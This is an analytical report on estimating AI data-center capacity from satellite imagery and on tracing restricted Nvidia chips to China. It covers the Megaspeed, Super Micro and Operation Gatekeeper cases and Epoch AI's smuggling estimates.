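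Epoch AI has six figures for the power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts were ready, which is 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this matches the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier. Multiplying it by 1.4, the usual ratio of total facility power to IT power, gives 144 megawatts, close to Epoch AI's estimate. This agreement supports the estimate, though Oracle and Crusoe may both have been repeating the same design specification.

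It is harder to tell when a building starts operating. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four of Abilene's eight buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle said 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now thinks the other two started in late May. They had looked finished from outside in March, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI's estimate of each building's capacity was about right, but it overstated the site's operating capacity by a factor of two.

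Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these smears, along with water vapor above the cooling towers, to judge which buildings are running at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Moving fans are evidence that the cooling is on, but they don't show how heavily the computers are being used.

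### Fairwater and the Amazon buildings

The cooling model works only if the analyst correctly identifies the type of machine. Epoch AI first treated the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water in a cooling tower removes far more heat than blowing dry air over pipes, so a fan on a tower indicates much more computing than a similar fan on a condenser.

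The size of the fans wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Tom's Hardware, citing Microsoft's description, reported that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, which is slightly wider than the fans on Google's evaporative towers at Omaha.

Epoch AI's published figures for Fairwater were also too high. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, about a gigawatt each, though it described these estimates as more speculative than its others. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 440 to 520 megawatts in total, about half the earlier per-building figure.

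Microsoft has since redesigned the site, which Epoch AI now expects to have eleven buildings. But the first building's cooling already looked complete in September 2025, so the redesign doesn't explain that building's lower figure. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for Fairwater and relies on disclosures, filings, images and data about chips.

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, so analysts have to rely more on documents. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack. For now the gap is serious, because Amazon is among the biggest builders and its site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any on the hub.

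### Checking company announcements

Satellite images are more dependable for checking whether a company has built what it says it has. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of the data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its developer, Khazna Data Centers. The company announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site with 20 data halls, and a free image from the day before showed that work on the ground had begun.

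On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and bare ground was still visible at the eastern end. Later images make it very unlikely that they put up the steel in the 18 days in between. Workers still seemed to be laying concrete in May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August.

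The federation concedes in its report that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." The schedule was also optimistic. The company first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by the following April it had moved the date for the initial phase to December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so an experienced reader might have doubted the first date without buying any satellite images.

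Epoch AI did a similar check on Colossus 2. In January 2026 Musk said the site had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested, too little to run the 550,000 chips planned for the site at full power even in winter. Even if the true figure was twice that, it was still well below a gigawatt. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. It later estimated IT power at about 490 megawatts in April and 946 in mid-June, so the forecast was roughly right.

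Other forecasts were less accurate. When the hub opened in November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt of total power in July 2026. That requires seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and Epoch AI now estimates that the seventh and eighth started around November 1.

### The gas turbines at Memphis

The federation's other case is xAI's first Memphis site. The pictures of its 35 gas turbines came from a flight on March 31, 2025, for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit that opposed the turbines.

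It is less clear whether xAI broke the law. The federation's report calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" of a permit for 15 temporary ones, but neither side's position in the local dispute matches that. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines on July 2, 2025, three months after the flight. The Southern Environmental Law Center maintained in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI had installed all 35 unlawfully, without any permits. The Tri-State Defender later wrote that more than 30 temporary turbines had run under a 364-day provision. If that provision applied, xAI didn't yet need a permit for any of them; otherwise all 35 were illegal, not just the 20 above the supposed limit.

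The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organization, and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against the July permit and the county's handling of the earlier, temporary turbines. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one in December, the Memphis Flyer reported. The board treated the appeal as moot, which left open whether the temporary turbines had been legal. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency closed a loophole that had let operators class such turbines as "nonroad engines," but the new rule did not settle what xAI could lawfully do in Memphis a year earlier.

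A federal court is now considering a similar argument about the turbines in Southaven that power Colossus 2. The NAACP alleged in its complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Mississippi's regulator exempts turbines on trailers for up to a year. The environmental lawyers reply that federal law counts these turbines as stationary because they can't move under their own power.

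On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as reported in Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet found that xAI broke the law, and the ruling doesn't cover the Memphis turbines.

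In this dispute, satellite images have been most useful for counting turbines. The groups that sued in April 2026 thought Southaven had 33, and the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some may have arrived after the regulator's count, which would be another reason to keep buying images. At the first Memphis site, Cleanview counted 12, which is within the permitted 15 and matches the number the federation's report had found in an image from the previous October.

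### How much of the world's AI computing does the hub cover?

The hub opened with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their share of the AI computing delivered worldwide at about 15 percent. By September 2026 the hub had 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the total. On December 3 Epoch AI put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the share compares two estimates, one of the computing at each site and one of all the AI chips sold.

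Adding about ten sites after September raised the estimate by only two percentage points, presumably because the world's stock of chips was also growing. The missing share includes many data centers below 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage and are harder to recognize. The hub also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and it covers the United States best. Any data centers built to avoid notice would be missing too.

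Covering 46 percent of the world's computing is very good for research on the largest American sites. It is much less useful for showing that a company or country has no more computing than it admits, since more than half of the total could be elsewhere.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI's hub opened, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study policy on computing power, argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, they thought the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption would be hard to extract from images. The report partly disagrees, arguing that images are good for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Its author had also worked on the hub, so its assessment is not entirely independent.

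Later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. But this is an estimate of capacity, and Heim and Pilz were writing about consumption. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and analysts can't tell from an ordinary photograph where in that range a site falls on a given day.

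Heat-sensing satellites might help analysts measure data centers. SatVu launched one in March 2026 with 3.5-meter resolution, and the federation's report suggests it could detect heat from data halls, chillers and substations. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones to tell when a site is running.

Heim and Pilz were mostly right about chips. According to the federation's report, images taken before the roof goes on might reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Epoch AI gets the type of chip, and often the number, from company statements and estimates of chip ownership. This works for an American company that wants investors to know what it has bought, but it would work much less well for data centers such as those planned in Xinjiang, where an owner with restricted chips has a strong reason not to disclose them.

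Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips, which matters for tracking the spread of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of xAI's first Memphis site, which had been used to train and run a competitor's models. In the next satellite image, the only change Epoch AI noted was new solar panels.

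## How are restricted AI chips traced to China?

Analysts looking for smuggled chips follow the purchases, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. A server may therefore have had several owners before it is first used. To prove illegal diversion, an analyst has to show that restricted chips ended up in China without a license. Public records tend to cover the legal part of the route best, because the people moving the goods have no reason to lie about it.

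### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity. Its owners registered it in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and it split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, so accounts of its age differ. Within about two years of the split, it was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

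For The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reporters searched ImportGenius, a commercial database of trade records. They found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. The reporters also visited Megaspeed's Singapore office and found two employees there.

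Bloomberg published a larger total in late 2025. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, since 2023. More than half were Blackwells, then Nvidia's latest generation, according to Thairath Online.

Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's own inspections had cataloged Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That leaves about 50,000 chips that the inspections did not account for. Epoch AI values these at roughly $1.7 billion and counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because it thinks most were Blackwells.

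Anyone can buy the customs data, so outsiders could have worked out the import total themselves. But they couldn't have collected the inspection figure, which required access to the data centers and reached Bloomberg through a leak. Without the leak, Bloomberg would have known only that the company was a very large importer, which isn't suspicious in itself for a company that rents out computers.

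### What the gap of 50,000 chips proves

The gap is good evidence that Nvidia had not seen all the hardware Megaspeed imported, but much weaker evidence that the rest went to China.

Some of the chips may have been waiting for a data center. 50,000 chips of this mix would need about 100 megawatts of IT power, based on published figures for xAI's two Memphis sites. Internal Megaspeed records, which Reuters reviewed a year later, list a proposed deal for a 100-megawatt facility in Malaysia that was due to open in two phases during 2026. The chips could have been in storage until then, but leaving $1.7 billion of fast-aging hardware unused is expensive, so this explanation gets weaker with each month.

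The import total could also be too high. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries' customs offices might have recorded an import, and the server would count twice unless Bloomberg removed duplicates. Megaspeed may also have lawfully sold some machines to another company in the region.

But the shortfall could also be larger than 50,000. Nvidia counted servers and racks, and its inspectors may not have opened every one. Tom's Hardware mentions other smuggling cases in which people removed the chips from servers after an inspection. Epoch AI's model of smuggling includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which seems right given how little evidence there is about where they went.

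Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. A Megaspeed spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's services were permitted cloud activity, according to Crypto News Navigator. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported on November 12 that the company had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A published list of serial numbers and locations could explain much of the gap. Because Megaspeed is paying for the count, outsiders would want to check a sample.

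The company was in the news again that month because of reports that its former head, Alice Huang, had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and had helped to arrange smuggling. Reuters could not verify the reports. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

On November 23 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed six other companies in the region and will presume that any export license application should be denied. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. The Commerce and Justice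 departments confirmed in a joint statement that they have an investigation under way (TechPowerUp, *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*). A year after Bloomberg's report, the government had not publicly said where the 50,000 chips were.

### Megaspeed's internal contracts

On December 1, 2026, Reuters described 110 internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025 that total $13.3 billion (carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). That is nearly three times the customs figure, but the two measure different things. The records include deposits, loans, data center leases and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

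The contracts can connect hardware to a customer, which customs records can't. One entry is a $547 million order to buy 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres, a California company with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Another is a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules", apparently with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers to rent to Alibaba, so adding up the entries could count the same machines twice.

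None of the records show hardware arriving in China. Apex's largest agreements were for computing power in overseas data centers, not for the machines. Since 2023 the United States has restricted chip shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as well as to China, but until recently those subsidiaries could generally rent the same chips from others. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used the computers or whether Megaspeed had the export licenses it needed.

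So even private company documents, which are far more detailed than customs data, are at least as consistent with a legal rental business as with smuggling.

### A serial number in Shanghai

The clearest public evidence of a particular restricted machine in China came from a loan filing. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing included the rack's serial number, as lenders want to be able to identify their collateral. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the rack was in a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project.

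Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026). Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. Three days later it said the rack was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under license in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

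This evidence includes a model, a maker, an earlier location and a later one, which makes it far more precise than a customs total. But the filing is only the borrower's claim about what is in the building, and nobody has publicly explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

The connection with Megaspeed also proves little. Shuoyao confirmed that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a rendering of the Shanghai project to show investors its largest data center. But TechSpot notes no evidence that Megaspeed sent any Nvidia hardware there. Press reports name Aivres and Nvidia itself as Megaspeed's suppliers, not Gigabyte, so the rack was probably not one of the missing machines. Even if it was, it would account for only 72 of the 50,000 chips.

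### Covert Compute

C4ADS (2026) searched public records for chips more systematically in *Covert Compute*, published that September. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and reported the results from each separately.

The government records were procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. They show Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips that a document names explicitly. Finding them takes more than a simple keyword search because buyers often bundled the chips into much bigger orders covering many products and vendors, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). In an earlier project with The New York Times, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and for server models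 that would contain them.

As Epoch AI points out, selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. A university and its supplier therefore don't have to hide a sale from the Chinese authorities, and can name the chips in a public contract. These contracts are fairly good evidence that restricted chips were on sale in China. They don't show how the chips crossed the border, and a dealer may have imported some of them before the controls began.

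C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Government ties alone mean little, since the state runs most large Chinese universities. The defense ties matter more, although 56 chips would fill only seven ordinary AI servers.

The trade data showed 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly more than the roughly $245,000 Megaspeed paid for a server with H100s, so a typical shipment may have been a single server. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), another independent group, had already used export data to find six shipments worth $642,060. For example, Etron Vietnam sent 8 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. The two groups may have found some of the same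 shipments, so their results don't necessarily confirm each other.

The company registers produced the vaguest result. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. Firm evidence that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company would matter a great deal, because the 2023 rules could then have made the shipments to Malaysia illegal even if every chip stayed there.

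C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. That is hard to dispute, because the procurement search covered only six and a half months and left out any chip not named in a document.

### The desert data centers

In July 2025, Bloomberg published a study of investment approvals, tenders and company filings from western China. The documents described plans for about three dozen data centers in the deserts of Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Together, the centers were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy, most of them at one compound in Xinjiang.

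These were only plans, and developers have reasons to name the best chips available, because an impressive project is more likely to attract investors and official support. The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips.

US officials doubted that they could. People familiar with the government's investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no smuggling network able to supply so many, and two former senior officials estimated that all of China had around 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. But they may have been too confident. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 20,000 and 800,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, a range that puts the officials' figure near the bottom.

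Nobody appears to have established since then how many of the 115,000 chips arrived. If they were H100s, they would need roughly 160 megawatts, enough for the cooling equipment at the main compound to be visible in satellite images. Images could show whether the developers had finished the buildings, but not whether the chips inside were restricted ones, because Chinese-made chips need cooling too.

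Local media described plans for up to 800,000 servers at the Shanghai project, but the loan filings mention one GB300 rack, a server with GB200 chips, and some servers with older Nvidia chips that another local company had pledged as collateral for a loan.

### What prosecutors found

Prosecutors can seize goods and read messages, and they have uncovered much larger diversions than C4ADS found in public records. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty, while Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. It also drew on court documents for details such as a $10.8 million purchase of 60 H100 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips. The network sought about 7,000 chips in all.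 Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 that reached China.

A far bigger case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In early 2026, prosecutors charged people connected with the company, including one of its founders. They allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a Southeast Asian company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure for only some of the servers that allegedly reached China, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested these claims.

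| Case | Main evidence | Scale | How far it follows the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Customs data, leaked inspection results | $4.6 billion imported, about 50,000 chips unaccounted for | To Malaysia and Indonesia |
| *Covert Compute* | Procurement contracts, shipment records | About $15 million | To Hong Kong and Chinese buyers |
| Desert data centers | Approvals and tenders | 115,000 chips | Plans only |
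| Operation Gatekeeper | Seizures, messages, a guilty plea | At least $160 million | 1,776 chips believed to have reached China |
| Super Micro | Messages and company records | $2.5 billion alleged | $510 million said to have reached China |

C4ADS found chips worth less than a tenth of the Gatekeeper figure and about 0.6 percent of the Super Micro figure. The Megaspeed total is larger than either, but it covers imports the company declared openly.

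Outsiders do not seem to have found the Gatekeeper network before the charges, and customs data would probably have been little help. Tom's Hardware describes a late-2025 case, apparently this one, in which the smugglers falsified documents and relabeled the hardware, so a search for restricted chips by name would have missed the relabeled shipments.

Part of the Super Micro scheme was visible months before the indictment. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months, and it repeatedly mentioned Super Micro as a popular brand on the black market. One dealer had reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips. The reporters had found the Chinese end of the trade but had not identified the Southeast Asian company, and Epoch AI says it is still unclear how many of the servers they saw came through that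 company.

The Commerce Department apparently knew about that company long before the indictment, since it had already put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to it by then. The company appears in the indictment only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that it is based in Bangkok and that US officials suspect Alibaba was one of several final customers. Bloomberg got this from people familiar with the matter, not from trade records.

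Prosecutors also compared what the company bought with what it could use, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed. The indictment says Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. An analyst with good customs data and a list of the company's data centers might have noticed the same mismatch, but the prosecutors could also describe how brokers sent the servers to China. Private communications have been valuable in other cases too, judging by the title of Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

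### Why chips are harder to follow than ships or silos

AI chips are harder to track than missile silos, which stay in place, or ships, which keep their hull numbers when they change names. A chip is small enough to carry in a suitcase. Ships can easily carry a full GB300 rack, which weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, although Jensen Huang has argued that Nvidia's latest systems are too big to smuggle. The 50,000 chips missing from the Megaspeed inspections would fit in about 700 such racks, which one warehouse could hold.

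Chips and the servers that hold them have serial numbers, but very few public documents list those numbers. The Shanghai rack was an exception because a bank wanted to know exactly what it was lending against. A customs entry for a server may not even name the chips inside it. When Singapore charged three men in 2025 over server shipments to Malaysia, the home affairs minister could say only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", Fortune (2025) reported. Even with police and customs officers to ask, he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

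Resale makes the chips harder to trace. A distributor can lawfully sell a server to a company in Malaysia, which sells it to a broker, who has it shipped to Hong Kong. Each sale may leave a record in a different country, but these records are often private, and a single false label can stop an outsider from connecting them.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese startup that got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips by renting 32 racks from an Indonesian company, in a deal that seems to have been legal. No customs record would show the startup's part in it, because only data crosses China's border. New US rules require licenses for some overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. To check whether the data centers comply, an outsider would need their customer lists, which cloud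 companies don't normally publish.

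## How many smuggled chips go unseen?

Adding up the known cases doesn't give a total, because nobody knows how many smugglers have escaped notice. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to account for them and estimated that 660,000 H100e of computing capacity had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It gave a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, but about a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be true of Nvidia's worldwide sales even if smuggled chips matter a lot to China.

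Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The diversion method starts from chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the resale method starts from sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip must be diverted and then resold, so the two methods should give similar totals.

### Starting from the known cases

The diversion method begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two disputed cases make up nearly 90 percent of the total.

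Epoch AI then discounts the doubtful cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also takes about 20 percent off everything to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

The last step is to divide the known volume by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that becomes publicly known. Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25 percent, which multiplies the known volume by about four. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent) influenced Epoch AI's estimate, and it argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender often discover the earlier shipments too.

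That argument works well for a large scheme with years of invoices and messages, but less well for a broker who sells a few servers and stops. There are also few investigators. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, count six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

The detection rate covers everything that prosecutors, reporters and researchers have found. The rate for public records alone would be far lower. The shipments and contracts that C4ADS (2026) identified cover perhaps 500 chips, about 0.1% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved.

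### A simplified calculation

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. The following calculation is much simpler and uses one middle value for each input:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,500 H100e
- All other cases: 30,000 H100e
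- Sum after the 20 percent discount for bad reports: 153,000 H100e

The total is 612,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.53 million at 10 percent, and 191,000 at 80 percent. The same evidence gives totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on a detection rate that is largely a guess. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of about 530,000 for this method, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

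The lowest result is smaller than the total from the original list of cases, because the discounts outweigh the allowance for undetected smuggling. That result is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. In the simplified calculation, the total exceeds 300,000 only if the detection rate is below about 51 percent.

Epoch AI also gives two upper limits for the rate, 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a footnote, and does not seem to have published the code that would show which it used. The footnote's median of 24.5 percent matches a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) from 10 to 60 percent, and Epoch AI used that kind of distribution for the number of sellers. But a range of 10 to 80 percent would have a median of about 28 percent, which gives 541,000 in the simplified calculation, closer to the published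 530,000. The choice mostly affects the low end of the estimate, which is 255,000 with the 60 percent limit and 191,000 with the 80 percent limit.

### Counting the sellers

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this method and most of its inputs for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

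Their number of sellers comes mainly from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China. The reporters had direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150. Epoch AI kept that range for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer articles gave a count.

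The volume per seller is much less certain. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, but they also described single orders of 2,000 or more. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Epoch AI raised the upper limit for April to July 2025. US restrictions had cut off the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, so buyers had more reason to look for smuggled chips.

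Another simplified calculation, for 2024, uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. About 75 sellers with 1,570 chips each a year makes 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that such sellers handle around 82 percent of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which brings the total to 144,000. If each seller handled 17 chips a month, the total would be under 19,000, and at 1,000 a month it would be about 1.1 million.

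Epoch AI's resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for the whole period through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the quantities implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This total is a limited check on the model because some listings may be fake, one seller may run several storefronts, and the biggest deals probably never appear online. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

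Epoch AI combined its two methods by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion method, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both methods occasionally produce very high totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary total still gives a high result, which raises the median.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

ChinaTalk, an online publication about China and technology, published the third main estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, shortly after the Super Micro charges in March 2026. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

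| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | Same figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

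The estimates for 2024 are closer in number of chips than in H100 equivalents because they are based on different assumptions about the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counts each chip from that year as one H100, while Epoch AI thinks the CNAS model includes many older A100s, which are much slower.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is only weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. If The Wall Street Journal had found 35 distributors instead of 70, all three estimates for 2024 would probably be lower but would still agree with one another.

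The models' estimates also change in response to the same news. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high, mostly because reporters had since found a much larger market.

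Epoch AI's own two methods are a somewhat better check on each other, since one depends on the detection rate and the other on the number of sellers. They still share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may have come through the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI averages the two totals rather than adding them, so the shared evidence isn't counted twice. The two intervals overlap, but they are so wide that this was to be expected.

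ChinaTalk has another, more independent check on its total. A colleague separately estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its AI models, and both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e. This check is less relevant to smuggling because smuggled chips are only 452,000 H100e of that total, so halving them would change it by 8 percent. The largest part, about a million H100e, is computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which none of the smuggling estimates include.

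### New evidence since April

Megaspeed may matter less than Epoch AI assumed. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia now says it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses, and two of the eight data center operators it said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and Megaspeed is removed from the list, the simplified total at a 25 percent detection rate falls from 612,000 to about 435,000.

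Other reporting would raise the estimate. Grunewald cites an article in The Information in which two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than the total of 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list, though some of the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

If those chips are added to the list, the detection rate should go up too, because a newly discovered case that large would mean that investigators had detected a bigger share of the smuggling. Dividing by 25 percent again would raise the total by about 770,000 even if every chip were only an H100. An analyst who keeps the rate fixed turns every new allegation into about three times as many chips.

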